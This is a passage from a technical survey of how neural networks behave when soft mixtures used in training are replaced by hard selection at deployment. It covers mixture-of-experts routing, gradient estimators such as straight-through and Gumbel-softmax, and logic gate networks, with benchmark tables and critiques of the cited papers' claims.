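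The closest thing to a measurement on unchanged weights comes from *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026). The paper studies a small language model, with six layers and 31 million weights, in which gates decide which earlier positions in a text the attention may use. During training, soft gates scaled the attention to each of up to 512 positions. At deployment, a hard gate kept only the top 64 for each token.

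With its soft gates, the model had a perplexity of 48.7. A perplexity of 50 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Aquino-Michaels then froze the model and trained new gates to predict which 64 positions received the most attention. With hard selection by these gates, perplexity rose to 601.6, an increase in loss of 2.5 per token. The same procedure on a model trained without gates raised perplexity from 37.3 to 48.6.

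The new gates were about equally good at finding the right positions in both models, with scores of 0.80 and 0.84 out of 1, so poor selection does not explain the twelvefold difference in perplexity. More likely, the rest of the soft-trained model had adapted to the soft scaling and could not work without it. The experiment replaced the gates as well as the selection rule, so the increase is not purely a discretization gap. The experiment is also far from the setting of Rastegar's theorem, which covers one layer and one selected expert. Here each layer keeps 64 positions and discards up to 448, and many positions may lie close to the cutoff.

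The soft-trained model's gates had learned little that was useful for hard selection. Models trained with fixed random gates reached a perplexity of 49.8, only 2.2% worse than with learned gates. The difference was much larger when Aquino-Michaels froze a model trained without gates and trained only the gates, which lowered perplexity from 46.9 with random gates to 37.3. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model with 28 layers. With its attention layers frozen, perplexity was 31.6 points lower with learned gates than with random ones, but the difference shrank to 6.9 points when eight layers were free to adapt. Aquino-Michaels attributes this to the model adapting to whatever the gates do, which leaves the gates with less to learn.

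## Do mixture-of-experts language models have this mismatch?

Standard mixture-of-experts language models do not switch from soft mixtures to hard selection, because they run the same number of experts per token in training and deployment. The mismatch arises if an engineer changes that number after training, or if all the experts run during training but only a few run in the deployed model.

### How top-k routing works

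For each token, a layer with N experts goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives one logit per expert.
2. A softmax over all N logits turns them into probabilities p_i.
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest probabilities. Call this set T.
4. It runs only those experts, multiplies each output g_i by a weight w_i, and adds the results to its own input.

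The layer's output is therefore

x + Σ_{i in T} w_i g_i

Models differ in how they set the weights, as Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*. The open models OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 use the raw probabilities, w_i = p_i, so the weights of the selected experts add up to less than 1. Granite and Qwen3 renormalize by dividing each selected expert's probability by the sum over the selected experts, so the weights add up to 1. For three experts with logits 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the top two experts get weights of 0.665 and 0.245 under the raw rule, and 0.731 and 0.269 with renormalization.

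Top-k routing therefore makes a hard selection of experts but combines their outputs softly. If k is 8, each expert's output is always combined with seven others before it reaches the next layer, so the experts can learn to correct one another's errors, as they did under the 1991 blend loss. This is harmless as long as k stays the same after training.

However, even a twofold difference in output scale between training and inference can matter. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) describes a way of estimating router gradients that draws one expert at random and halves its output, but only during training. This mismatch seriously hindered training. The paper's method, SparseMixer, therefore halves the output only if the drawn expert is not the top-scoring one. Inference always uses the top-scoring expert, whose output now has the same scale in both phases.

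### Changing the number of experts after training

Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts and runs 8 of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned version with different numbers of experts per token, without changing its weights. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%.

| Active experts | Perplexity, raw weights | Perplexity, renormalized | MMLU, raw weights | MMLU, renormalized |
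|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.66 | 105,420 | 36.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 15.28 | 27,852 | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| 8 (as in training) | 10.89 | not tested | 53.9% | not tested |
| 16 | 10.75 | 88.76 | 53.1% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 12.69 | not tested | 48.7% | not tested |
| 64 | 34.44 | not tested | 34.7% | not tested |

With raw weights, doubling the number of selected experts barely changes the loss, while halving it raises the loss by 0.34 per token. The last row, which Cheng and colleagues label "dense", is a full soft mixture because each layer has exactly 64 experts. It shows the discretization gap in reverse, since OLMoE was trained with a hard selection of 8 experts and blending all 64 raises its loss by 1.15 per token.

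Other models also got worse with every expert active. Perplexity rose from 8.38 to 46.14 in the base version of OLMoE, from 7.89 to 39.05 in a Granite model with 40 experts per layer, and from 9.22 to 23.43 in one with 32. In the Granite models, the weights add up to 1 however many experts are active, so a change in their total cannot be the cause. In OLMoE, the eight original experts keep their weights for a given input, and the other 56 add their outputs. A likely reason for the harm is that the layer did not compute those extra outputs during training, so the router never learned how useful they are.

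Renormalizing does far more damage, because OLMoE was trained with raw weights. Suppose the two largest probabilities for a token are 0.10 and 0.08. Renormalizing divides both by their sum, 0.18, which gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44 and makes both experts' outputs 5.6 times larger. The layer's input x keeps its size, so the experts' outputs become much too large relative to it, and the next layer receives a vector unlike those in training. This happens in all 16 layers. With two active experts, renormalizing multiplies perplexity by 1,894, an average factor of 1.6 per layer.

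Cheng and colleagues predicted that renormalizing would do more harm at smaller widths, because fewer experts hold less of the probability, which makes the multiplier larger. The measurements match this prediction. The harm depends more on how strongly the layer magnifies each leading expert than on the total weight, which is 1 after renormalizing at any width. The total weight is also 1 when all 64 experts run, and perplexity is then only 34.44.

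### Switching off half of the experts

Operators may also want to remove experts entirely to save memory. Cheng and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by their activation on a sample of web text, switched off the lower half, and compared four ways of running what was left:

- **Removal** takes the disabled experts out before the softmax, selects replacements, and applies the model's own weight rule.
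- **Freezing** keeps the original selection and weights but drops the outputs of the disabled experts.
- **Renormalizing** does the same as freezing, then scales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
- **Raw re-routing** selects replacements and weights them by their original probabilities.

The table shows the resulting perplexities.

| Model | Rule in training | Intact | Removal | Freezing | Renormalizing | Raw re-routing |
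|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Raw | 10.89 | 233 | 799 | 16,073 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Raw | 9.00 | 45.2 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 16.6 |
| Granite, 3 billion weights | Renormalized | 7.89 | 44.3 | 113 | 74.0 | 10,302 |
| Granite, 1 billion weights | Renormalized | 9.22 | 73.3 | 256 | 187 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | Renormalized | 8.01 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 112 |

In every model, the worst method is the one that departs from the weight rule the model was trained with. Renormalizing scales up the experts' outputs in OLMoE and DeepSeek, and raw re-routing scales them down in Granite and Qwen3. Freezing and renormalizing use the same routing procedure, so the difference between 17.2 and 258,622 in DeepSeek comes from the weights alone.

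Removing experts can harm a model even when the rule matches. With frozen experts, DeepSeek's perplexity only about doubled, but its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 25.0% on MMLU and from 66.2% to 0.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The choice of experts also matters. When Cheng and colleagues froze randomly chosen halves of the larger Granite model, its perplexity was between 11,428 and 93,759 instead of 113.

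### Training for several numbers of experts

*Elastic MoE* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trouble with additional experts to their not having been trained together. A model that runs two experts per token in training trains one pair at a time. If it runs six after training, each token involves 15 pairs, 14 of which would not have run together for that token in training.

To test this explanation, they counted how often each pair of experts ran together and compared the counts in training with those at larger widths. The counts diverged as more experts ran, and performance eventually fell. This correlation is weak evidence for the explanation, because running more experts always creates new pairs, whatever causes the decline.

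Their remedy provides a better test. For each token, training draws a pool size between the usual k and a larger number, takes that many of the top-scoring experts, and runs k of them chosen at random. With k = 2 and a pool of eight, each pair has a 1 in 28 chance of being chosen. This trains more combinations of experts, while each token still uses only k. An added loss, equal to the entropy of the router's probabilities apart from a constant, pushes those probabilities away from an even split so that the top experts are clear when only a few can run.

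The table compares this method with ordinary top-k training. Each model first learned from 50,000 examples, and the scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Half the usual experts | Usual number | Twice the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B with 32 small added experts | Top-k | 45.48 | 47.88 | 48.05 |
| LLaMA2-7B with 32 small added experts | Elastic | 45.68 | 48.22 | 49.00 |
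| OLMoE | Top-k | 35.31 | 41.35 | 41.09 |
| OLMoE | Elastic | 37.81 | 41.97 | 43.13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Top-k | 47.18 | 51.07 | 50.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Elastic | 50.13 | 52.78 | 54.19 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Top-k | 69.64 | 71.60 | 70.96 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Elastic | 70.45 | 71.75 | 72.93 |

Gu and colleagues describe a rapid decline in performance beyond the usual number of experts, but doubling that number lowered the ordinary models' scores by at most 0.6 points. This fits the small change in OLMoE's perplexity between 8 and 16 experts. Halving the number lowered scores by 2.0 to 6.0 points. With elastic training, doubling raised scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points, although halving still lowered them by 1.3 to 4.2.

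Leaving out the random combinations lowered the LLaMA2 model's score with six experts from 49.50 to 48.15. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this supports the idea that experts need to be trained together.

*Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) varies k, the number of active experts, during training. Each layer draws a new k between 1 and 6 in every forward pass. The experiments started from a model with 20 billion weights, 56 layers and 96 experts, which had been trained on a trillion tokens with one active expert per layer. Each version was then trained on another 80 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

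| k | Trained and run with k experts | Trained with k experts, run with one | Matryoshka model run with k experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.23 | 54.23 | 54.61 |
| 2 | 55.73 | 43.74 | 56.11 |
| 4 | 56.10 | 46.92 | 56.69 |
| 6 | 57.03 | 45.40 | 56.72 |

One Matryoshka model performed about as well as each of the four specialized models at that model's width, and it used the training tokens of one model instead of four. The specialized models lost 9 to 12 points when they ran with a single expert. They had started from a model that worked with a single expert, so continuing to train with a larger group for only 8% more tokens made the leading expert unreliable on its own.

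The Matryoshka model avoids this because it sometimes uses only its top expert during training. The effect resembles that of the single-expert loss of 1991, which scores each expert's output separately. The Matryoshka model's router also ranks the experts far more consistently when the number of active experts changes, so a smaller group is usually part of the larger one. The benefit does not depend on the earlier training with one expert. Among models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens, the Matryoshka model scored 41.08 with one active expert, while models trained with two, four or six scored between 30.92 and 36.07.

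### Training every expert and running a few

Some designs reintroduce the switch from soft to hard selection on purpose. *HyperRouter* (2023) starts training with two active experts and gradually raises the number until all of them run. A model that uses fewer experts after training therefore runs differently from how it did at the end of training.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Training, Sparse Inference*, run every expert throughout training but only some at inference. They suspected that top-k models need so many weights because each token trains only the selected experts. If all the experts run, they all learn from every token, and the router receives the full gradient of the soft mixture.

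To make the later selection less harmful, they add a term to the usual language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + α · (average entropy of each token's weights − entropy of the average weights)

This term encourages the model to use only a few experts for each token but to use all experts evenly overall, like the two penalties in the autoencoder of Nikolic and colleagues. At inference, the model runs either a fixed number of experts or all experts whose weight is above a threshold. For a model with 32 experts per feed-forward layer, one threshold excludes experts with less than 1.5% of the weight, about half of an equal share.

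The sparse version of Pan and colleagues' largest model had a perplexity of 13.89 while using 29% of its hidden-layer weights. An ordinary dense model of the same size, which uses all its weights for every token, reached 12.98. At 3 billion weights the figures were 15.48 and 14.77, and at 1 billion the sparse version was slightly better, at 20.37 compared with 20.48. These figures compare separately trained networks, so the differences between them are not discretization gaps. Calculating the gap would require each model's perplexity with all its own experts active, which their tables do not include.

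Their test of α gives more direct evidence about the switch. The table compares two strengths of the additional loss in the feed-forward layers of the largest model.

| α | Perplexity with 29% of hidden-layer weights active | Perplexity with 24% active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.0004 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

The stronger push to concentrate on a few experts made little difference to perplexity at the milder setting but prevented most of the increase in perplexity at the stricter one. It slightly lowered average accuracy on other tasks at the milder setting, from 58.5% to 57.8%.

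Dense training also runs every expert on every token, so it doesn't provide the computational savings of a sparse model until deployment. But the deployed model takes up less memory than an ordinary mixture of experts with similar performance. Pan and colleagues' model scored 56.2% on average with 3 billion weights, while a conventional sparse model scored 56.0% with 4.9 billion. The conventional model did have a lower perplexity, at 14.93.

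### Better router gradients without a dense mixture at inference

Top-k training gives the router less information than dense training does. Let y = Σ_{i in T} p_i g_i be the combined output of the selected experts under the raw rule, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for expert j's logit is

p_j · δ · (g_j − y) if expert j ran, and −p_j · δ · y if it did not

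The formula does not contain the output g_j of an expert that did not run, so the gradient carries no information about whether selecting that expert would have helped. If the model renormalizes the weights over the selected experts, they depend only on the selected logits, and the other experts' logits receive no gradient.

DenseMixer supplies the missing information by running all the experts during training. The layer still passes on only the top-k output, but a straight-through gradient also uses the outputs of the other experts. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares DenseMixer with a method that runs only k experts. This method draws a group of k experts at random, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the sum of their logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, it selects the first and second experts with probability 0.665, the first and third with 0.245,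 and the second and third with 0.090.

The third expert therefore runs in 33.5% of the draws, whereas ordinary top-2 routing would never select it. Each expert's chance of selection (0.910, 0.755 and 0.335 here) varies smoothly with the logits, and ProbMoE uses these chances to calculate the router's gradient. At inference it takes the most probable group, which always consists of the k experts with the highest logits. Selection is therefore random in training and deterministic at inference, but only k experts run in both cases.

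Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several tasks. "Frozen router" means that training changed the rest of the model but not the router.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Law | Translation | Coding | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Frozen router | 44.88 | 22.50 | 28.29 | 17.80 | 36.05 |
| OLMoE | Top-k | 45.94 | 25.00 | 27.56 | 23.20 | 33.70 |
| OLMoE | DenseMixer | 47.00 | 27.90 | 30.32 | 24.40 | 37.50 |
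| OLMoE | ProbMoE | 50.19 | 29.00 | 31.63 | 22.80 | 39.29 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Frozen router | 53.37 | 33.01 | 32.75 | 35.20 | 38.29 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Top-k | 53.30 | 29.50 | 30.00 | 32.80 | 39.00 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | DenseMixer | 54.97 | 30.75 | 33.75 | 34.00 | 41.00 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | ProbMoE | 53.29 | 34.40 | 39.23 | 35.00 | 44.40 |

DenseMixer did better than ordinary top-k training in all ten comparisons, and ProbMoE did better in eight. Freezing the router also did better than training it the ordinary way in six of the ten, which suggests that the usual gradient did little to improve the router during this fine-tuning. ProbMoE's random draws have to be paired with a matching gradient. Combining them with DenseMixer's kind of gradient lowered the OLMoE mathematics score from about 50.2% to 46.6%.

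Training with these gradients does not prepare a model to use a different number of experts. When Zhao and colleagues let each token use between four and eight experts, OLMoE's score on the mathematics problems fell from 47.00% to 38.97% with DenseMixer training and from 45.94% to 38.59% with ordinary training. A version of ProbMoE trained with the same range scored 44.50%. All three used about five experts per token on average, so training with a varying number of experts made more difference than DenseMixer's denser gradient.

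Researchers have applied similar ideas at larger scales and during pretraining. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a scientific model with roughly a trillion weights, renormalizes the weights of its selected experts in the forward pass but sends gradients through the softmax over all experts. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) randomly selects among experts whose scores are close to the cutoff during training, so that a tiny difference no longer decides whether an expert learns from a token. In pretraining from scratch, this lowered validation loss by up to 0.04 and raised average task scores by 1.6 points, without adding computation at inference.

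### Staying soft in both phases

The mismatch also disappears if the model never makes a hard selection. Soft MoE, by Puigcerver and colleagues, avoids selection by blending tokens before the experts process them. But each blend draws on all the tokens in the input, and a model that generates text one token at a time does not yet have the later ones.

Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, blend the experts' internal weights instead. Their method, SMEAR, uses the router's probabilities to average the experts into one merged expert, then runs the input through it:

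output = f(x, Σ_i p_i θ_i)

θ_i denotes the internal weights of expert i, and f denotes the computation that all the experts share. Every step is the same in training and inference. Each step is also differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train the router.

Merging experts' weights can give a different result from blending their outputs. Suppose one expert computes max(0, x) and another max(0, −x). For x = 2, their outputs are 2 and 0, and an equal blend gives 1. Averaging their internal weights of 1 and −1 gives 0, so the merged expert outputs 0. SMEAR therefore needs experts that still work after merging, and it learns them by training with the merged expert throughout.

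The amount of computation SMEAR needs depends on how often the router makes a new routing decision. For experts with two weight matrices of size d × m, processing L tokens takes about 4Ldm operations, and averaging N experts takes 2Ndm. With 128 tokens and 8 experts, SMEAR needs 528dm operations, compared with 512dm for a single expert and 4,096dm for a full mixture of outputs. These figures assume one routing decision for the whole input. If each token had its own merged expert, the total would rise to 2,560dm, five times that of a single expert. Most mixture-of-experts language models make a separate routing decision for each token, so SMEAR would lose most of its advantage in them.

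Muqeeth and colleagues tested SMEAR by adding small experts to two networks whose original weights were almost all frozen. SMEAR matched the full mixture of outputs on a group of language tasks and did slightly worse on images from six domains. The full mixture ran 1.2 to 1.3 times slower, a much smaller difference than expected from the operation counts, probably because the frozen networks accounted for most of the computation. SMEAR also scored 1.5 points higher than Soft MoE on the images. They could not use Soft MoE on the language tasks because the model generated its answers token by token. SMEAR could be used there because its routers read only the average of the input, which this model processes in full before it starts to answer.

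## Does selecting hard during training remove the gap?

A network that uses only the highest-logit component in every training pass has no selection gap, because it runs the same computation in training and deployment. Kim calls this forward alignment. But argmax has no useful derivative, so each training method has to approximate the gradient, and a poor approximation can ruin the training.

### The straight-through estimator

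For one selection node, the straight-through estimator works in four steps:

1. Find the highest logit and output only that component's result, g_{i*}.
2. Run the rest of the network on this output and compute the loss.
3. Calculate δ, the slope of the loss at the hard output.
4. Update the logits as if the node had output the soft mixture h̄ = Σ_i w_i g_i:

∂L/∂z_j ≈ (δ/τ) · w_j · (g_j − h̄)

This is the soft mixture's gradient formula, but with δ computed from the hard selection's output. For example, suppose the node with AND, OR and XOR receives the input (1, 0) and should output 1, with squared error as the loss. The soft mixture outputs 0.335, so δ = 2(0.335 − 1) = −1.33. Hard selection outputs 0, so δ = −2. The logits move in the same directions as with the soft mixture, but 1.5 times as far.

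The straight-through estimator comes from a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) named it and called it "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that its gradients are wrong even on average. According to the paper, the gradients have the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily after passing through more hidden layers.

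Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, attribute the straight-through estimator's bias to a linear approximation. An exact gradient compares the loss under each component, which requires running the rest of the network once per component. The straight-through estimator runs it only once and estimates the other components' losses by extrapolating linearly from the slope at the selected output.

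If the loss is curved, this line can favour the worse component even at a single node. Suppose one component always outputs 0, another always outputs 1, and the target is 0.4. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, so the first component is better. At an output of 0 the slope is −0.8, so the line predicts that switching to 1 would lower the loss by 0.8, when it would actually raise it by 0.2. At an output of 1 the slope is 1.2, which pushes the node back towards 0. The node therefore keeps switching between the two components and never settles on the better one.

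This qualifies Kim's argument that hard selection forces a node to select a single option. The node cannot output an intermediate value such as 0.4, but its gradient still pushes it towards a blend.

Later estimators reduce the bias. ReinMax, from 2023, in effect averages the slopes at both ends of the line. In the example, the average of −0.8 and 1.2 is 0.2, which equals the true difference in loss, as it always does for squared error. However, ReinMax's gradients are noisier. On a small image model, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They propose two less noisy variants, which trained such models better than ReinMax did.

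### Adding Gumbel noise

With plain argmax, a component with a low logit never runs. The Gumbel-max trick gives every component a chance:

1. For each component, draw a random number U_i between 0 and 1 and compute the noise G_i = −ln(−ln U_i).
2. Add the noise to the logit, giving z_i + G_i.
3. Select the component with the highest sum.

The node then selects each component with a probability equal to its softmax weight at τ = 1. The example node selects AND 66.5% of the time, OR 24.5% and XOR 9%. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 2.25 and 0.37. The sums are 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37, so the node uses OR in this pass.

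The third step is still an argmax. Maddison and colleagues replaced it with a softmax over the noisy logits, as did Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) independently in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The same draws give weights of 0.184, 0.773 and 0.043 at τ = 1, and 0.053, 0.944 and 0.003 at τ = 0.5. The node again outputs a blend, but the weights change randomly from pass to pass. Jang and colleagues also proposed a straight-through version, which selects the component with the highest noisy logit and takes its gradient from the noisy blend.

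| Method | Output in training | Gradient taken from | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | Blend | The same blend | Exact for the blended network, but not for the hard one |
| Gumbel-softmax (soft with noise) | Noisy blend | The same noisy blend | Correct on average for the noisy blended network, but not for the hard one |
| Straight-through (hard) | Component with the highest logit | Blend | Extrapolates from the slope at the hard output |
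| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax (hard with noise) | Component with the highest noisy logit | Noisy blend | Extrapolates from the slope at a randomly chosen hard output |

The two soft methods follow the gradient of a well-defined loss, but that loss is for the soft mixture, not the network that will be deployed. The hard methods use the deployed network's hard selection during training, but Maddison and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that the gradients these methods follow are those of any loss function.

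In early tests, the first compromise worked better. Jang and colleagues trained networks to complete or generate handwritten digits and always evaluated them with hard selection. The table shows the test loss (lower is better).

| Task | Choices | Soft with noise | Hard with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing digits | Two-way | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Completing digits | Ten-way | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Generating digits | Two-way | 105.0 | 111.5 |
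| Generating digits | Ten-way | 101.5 | 107.8 |

The networks trained on blends did better in all four comparisons despite the mismatch. For generation, Jang and colleagues gradually lowered the temperature to 0.5 during training, which brought the blends closer to single components.

### Temperature in the backward pass

Dividing all the noisy logits by τ doesn't change which one is highest, so in both hard methods temperature affects only the gradient, not the node's output. Kim calls this temperature decoupling. A designer can therefore change τ during training without creating a selection gap. Temperature still affects the finished network indirectly, because the gradients determine the final logits.

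Noise reintroduces a small mismatch because the randomly selected component is not always the one with the highest logit. Kim shows that the average difference at a node equals the selection gap of a soft mixture at τ = 1. For the input (1, 0), the example node outputs 1 in 33.5% of passes under noisy hard selection but always outputs 0 when deployed. The mismatch disappears only as the probability of the leading component approaches 1.

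### Noisy hard selection on CIFAR-10

Yousefi and colleagues trained logic gate networks with noisy hard selection. Their main test, on CIFAR-10, used a network with 12 layers of 256,000 gates, in which soft training had left a gap of about 3 points. Noisy hard selection reduced the gap by 98%, to roughly 0.06 points, or about six of the 10,000 test images. The gap stayed small at all four depths they tried, from 6 to 12 layers. The share of neurons they classed as unused fell from 49.81% to 0.00%.

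The new method also trained faster, reaching the softly trained network's highest hard accuracy in 4.75 times fewer steps. Drawing the noise made each step about 5% slower, so the speed-up in running time was 4.5 times.

Yousefi and colleagues then removed the straight-through estimator but kept the noise, so the network trained on noisy blends. The noise alone sped up training and narrowed the gap. Adding hard selection narrowed the gap further but made training slightly slower.

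Final accuracy was between 54.6% and 57.5% at every temperature τ tested from 0.01 to 1, but only 48.0% at τ = 2. Networks trained at τ = 0.25 came within 1% of their best accuracy after 440,000 steps, compared with 918,000 at τ = 1 and 972,000 at τ = 0.01.

### Does noise flatten the loss?

Yousefi and colleagues explain these results with a lemma about curvature. It concerns the average loss when Gumbel noise g is added to the logits of a soft mixture:

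E[L(softmax((z + g)/τ))] = L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π²/(12τ²)) · Tr(H) + O(τ⁻³)

Here Tr(H) is the total curvature of the loss with respect to the scaled logits z/τ.

The proof uses a Taylor expansion. The noise shifts the scaled logits by g/τ. Its average has no effect, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Its variance enters through the second-order term, whose coefficient is half the Gumbel variance of π²/6, divided by τ². Minimizing the average loss therefore also penalizes curvature, as the random perturbations in SmoothDARTS do. The coefficient is 0.21 at τ = 2, 0.82 at τ = 1 and 82 at τ = 0.1, so Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a low temperature gives strong smoothing.

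That conclusion relies on the formula at small τ, where it is least reliable. The expansion is in powers of 1/τ, so the neglected terms are small only if τ is large. At τ = 0.1, 1/τ³ is 1,000 while 1/τ² is 100.

A node with two components shows how large the formula's error can be. Suppose the components output 0 and 1, their logits are 1 and 0, and the target is 0. At τ = 0.1, the blend without noise is 0.000045, and its squared error is practically zero. The formula predicts that noise adds about 0.0000014 to the loss. In fact, the noise makes the wrong component win 27% of the time, and the average loss is about 0.25. The formula fails here because it relies on the curvature at the starting point, which gives almost no information about the effect of such large shifts.

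The lemma also describes noisy blends, whereas the method outputs a single component, an objection Kim raises too. The formula therefore doesn't directly apply to the networks that Yousefi and colleagues trained.

Their measurements partly support the curvature account. The estimated trace fell as τ fell, and in a plot along two random directions the loss looked smoother after noisy hard training than after soft training. But the estimated traces were negative, which Yousefi and colleagues attribute to many small negative curvatures, and lowering an already negative trace doesn't necessarily flatten the loss. The noise may still help training, but the lemma doesn't establish why.

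### Separating the noise from the hard selection

Yousefi and colleagues' main comparison changes two things at once, since the new method both adds noise and selects hard. Kim tested soft and hard forward passes, each with and without noise. Kim trained six-layer networks on black-and-white MNIST or on CIFAR-10 with brightness thresholds. With these inputs, the whole gap comes from selection. Each table entry gives the gap at the end of training and the largest gap after the early phase, in percentage points.

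| Training | MNIST, τ = 0.5 | MNIST, τ = 1 | MNIST, τ = 2 | CIFAR-10, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 24 | 0.3 / 9 |
| Soft with noise | 0.2 / 7 | 0.2 / 17 | 2.1 / 40 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Hard | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Hard with noise | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 1.1 | −0.1 / 0.4 |

Kim concludes that the gap depends on the forward pass, not the noise. The results on MNIST at τ = 2 support this most clearly. The two methods with noise draw it from the same distribution, yet the gap peaked at 40 points with a soft forward pass and at 1.1 with a hard one. If noise were enough to close the gap, the softly trained network should have had a small gap too.

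The zeros for hard selection without noise are true by construction, so they are not evidence about training. The test of Kim's claim is the comparison between the two methods with noise, which used three runs of each. The difference has a p-value of 0.093, mainly because the soft networks' peaks varied a lot between runs. Kim is therefore wrong to say that all the findings are significant at the 0.05 level, although this difference is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

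The choice of τ = 2 also makes soft training look worse. At that temperature the soft mixture spreads its weights widely, while noisy hard selection still draws components with their τ = 1 probabilities. At τ = 1, where the weights match those probabilities, the gap peaked at 0.1 points for the soft mixture without noise, slightly below the 0.3 points for noisy hard selection. On MNIST, a large gap appeared only when a soft forward pass was combined with noise or a high temperature.

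On CIFAR-10, noise had the opposite effect. At τ = 2, adding noise to soft training lowered the peak gap from 9 points to 0.4, the same as for hard selection with noise. Kim's summary lists a peak of 3.5 points for soft training with noise on this dataset, but that figure comes from τ = 0.05 and is the size of a negative gap, meaning the hard network did better. Kim's CIFAR-10 results therefore agree with the ablation by Yousefi and colleagues, in which noise alone narrowed the gap on the same dataset.

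Kim suggests that a harder task may require the network to put more weight on individual gates instead of spreading it across several. This could explain why soft training with noise had small gaps on CIFAR-10, but not why it had a smaller peak there than soft training without noise.

Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than Kim's. Selecting hard in the forward pass is enough to remove the gap, or nearly all of it if there is noise. Whether noise helps or harms a softly trained network depends on the data. The benefit of selecting hard depends on when training stops, because ordinary soft training at τ = 1 left no measurable gap by the end on either dataset.

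### Failure at low temperatures

Noisy hard selection can greatly reduce accuracy. With it, Kim's networks reached about 98% accuracy on black-and-white MNIST at τ = 0.5 and above, but only about 50% at τ = 0.05. Its worst result on CIFAR-10 was 18.9%. Hard selection without noise never fell below 97.1% on MNIST.

Kim's explanation is that a low temperature concentrates the gradient on the selected gate. If the noise selects a poor gate early, training reinforces it, and the network cannot recover.

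The gradient formula suggests a somewhat different mechanism. As with soft mixtures, a very low temperature shrinks most gradients almost to zero. A node receives a sizeable gradient only if its two highest noisy logits are within about τ of each other. For two components with equal logits, this happens in 46% of passes at τ = 1 and in 2.5% at τ = 0.05. At the lower temperature, the factor 1/τ makes these gradients 20 times larger than at τ = 1. Learning then depends on rare, large, random updates. Jang and colleagues had already warned that low temperatures make the gradients highly variable.

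This failure is not inevitable. At τ = 0.05, Yousefi and colleagues' noisy hard networks reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about one percentage point below their best result. These networks took 602,000 steps to approach their highest accuracy, whereas Kim stopped after 60,000 steps, though with batches four times as large. Some of Kim's failed networks may therefore have needed more training. The learning rate, depth and image encoding also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the failures.

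Kim's remedy is CAGE (Confidence-Adaptive Gradient Estimation), which adjusts the backward temperature during training. After each step, it calculates the network's confidence c, the average over all nodes of the largest softmax weight at τ = 1. It smooths this value over recent steps and sets

τ_b = τ_max − (τ_max − τ_min) · (c − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K)

With 16 gates and Kim's temperature limits of 3.0 and 0.5, a confidence of 0.25 gives a temperature τ_b of 2.5, and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.77. The gradient therefore reaches many gates early in training and concentrates on fewer as confidence rises. Because τ_b affects only the backward pass, the gap stays at zero throughout training with plain hard selection.

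The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy that each method reached across five temperatures from 0.05 to 2.

| Training | MNIST, black and white | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 97.1–98.2% | 50.9–58.1% |
| Hard with CAGE | 98.1% | 57.6–58.1% |
| Hard with noise | 51.0–98.3% | 18.9–58.4% |
| Hard with noise and CAGE | 98.2–98.3% | 58.0–58.6% |

Hard selection without noise varied by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10, so temperature can matter a great deal even when it is not used in the forward pass. The narrow ranges for CAGE are less surprising because, in Kim's pseudocode, the confidence alone sets the backward temperature and the five fixed values are not used.

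CAGE matches the best fixed temperature to within 0.2 points, so its main benefit is that the designer doesn't have to find that temperature by trial. It doesn't remove the mismatch that noise causes. In one set of MNIST runs with both noise and CAGE, the gap still peaked at 9 points. Kim tested CAGE only on logic gate networks with layers of equal width.

### Which method trains faster?

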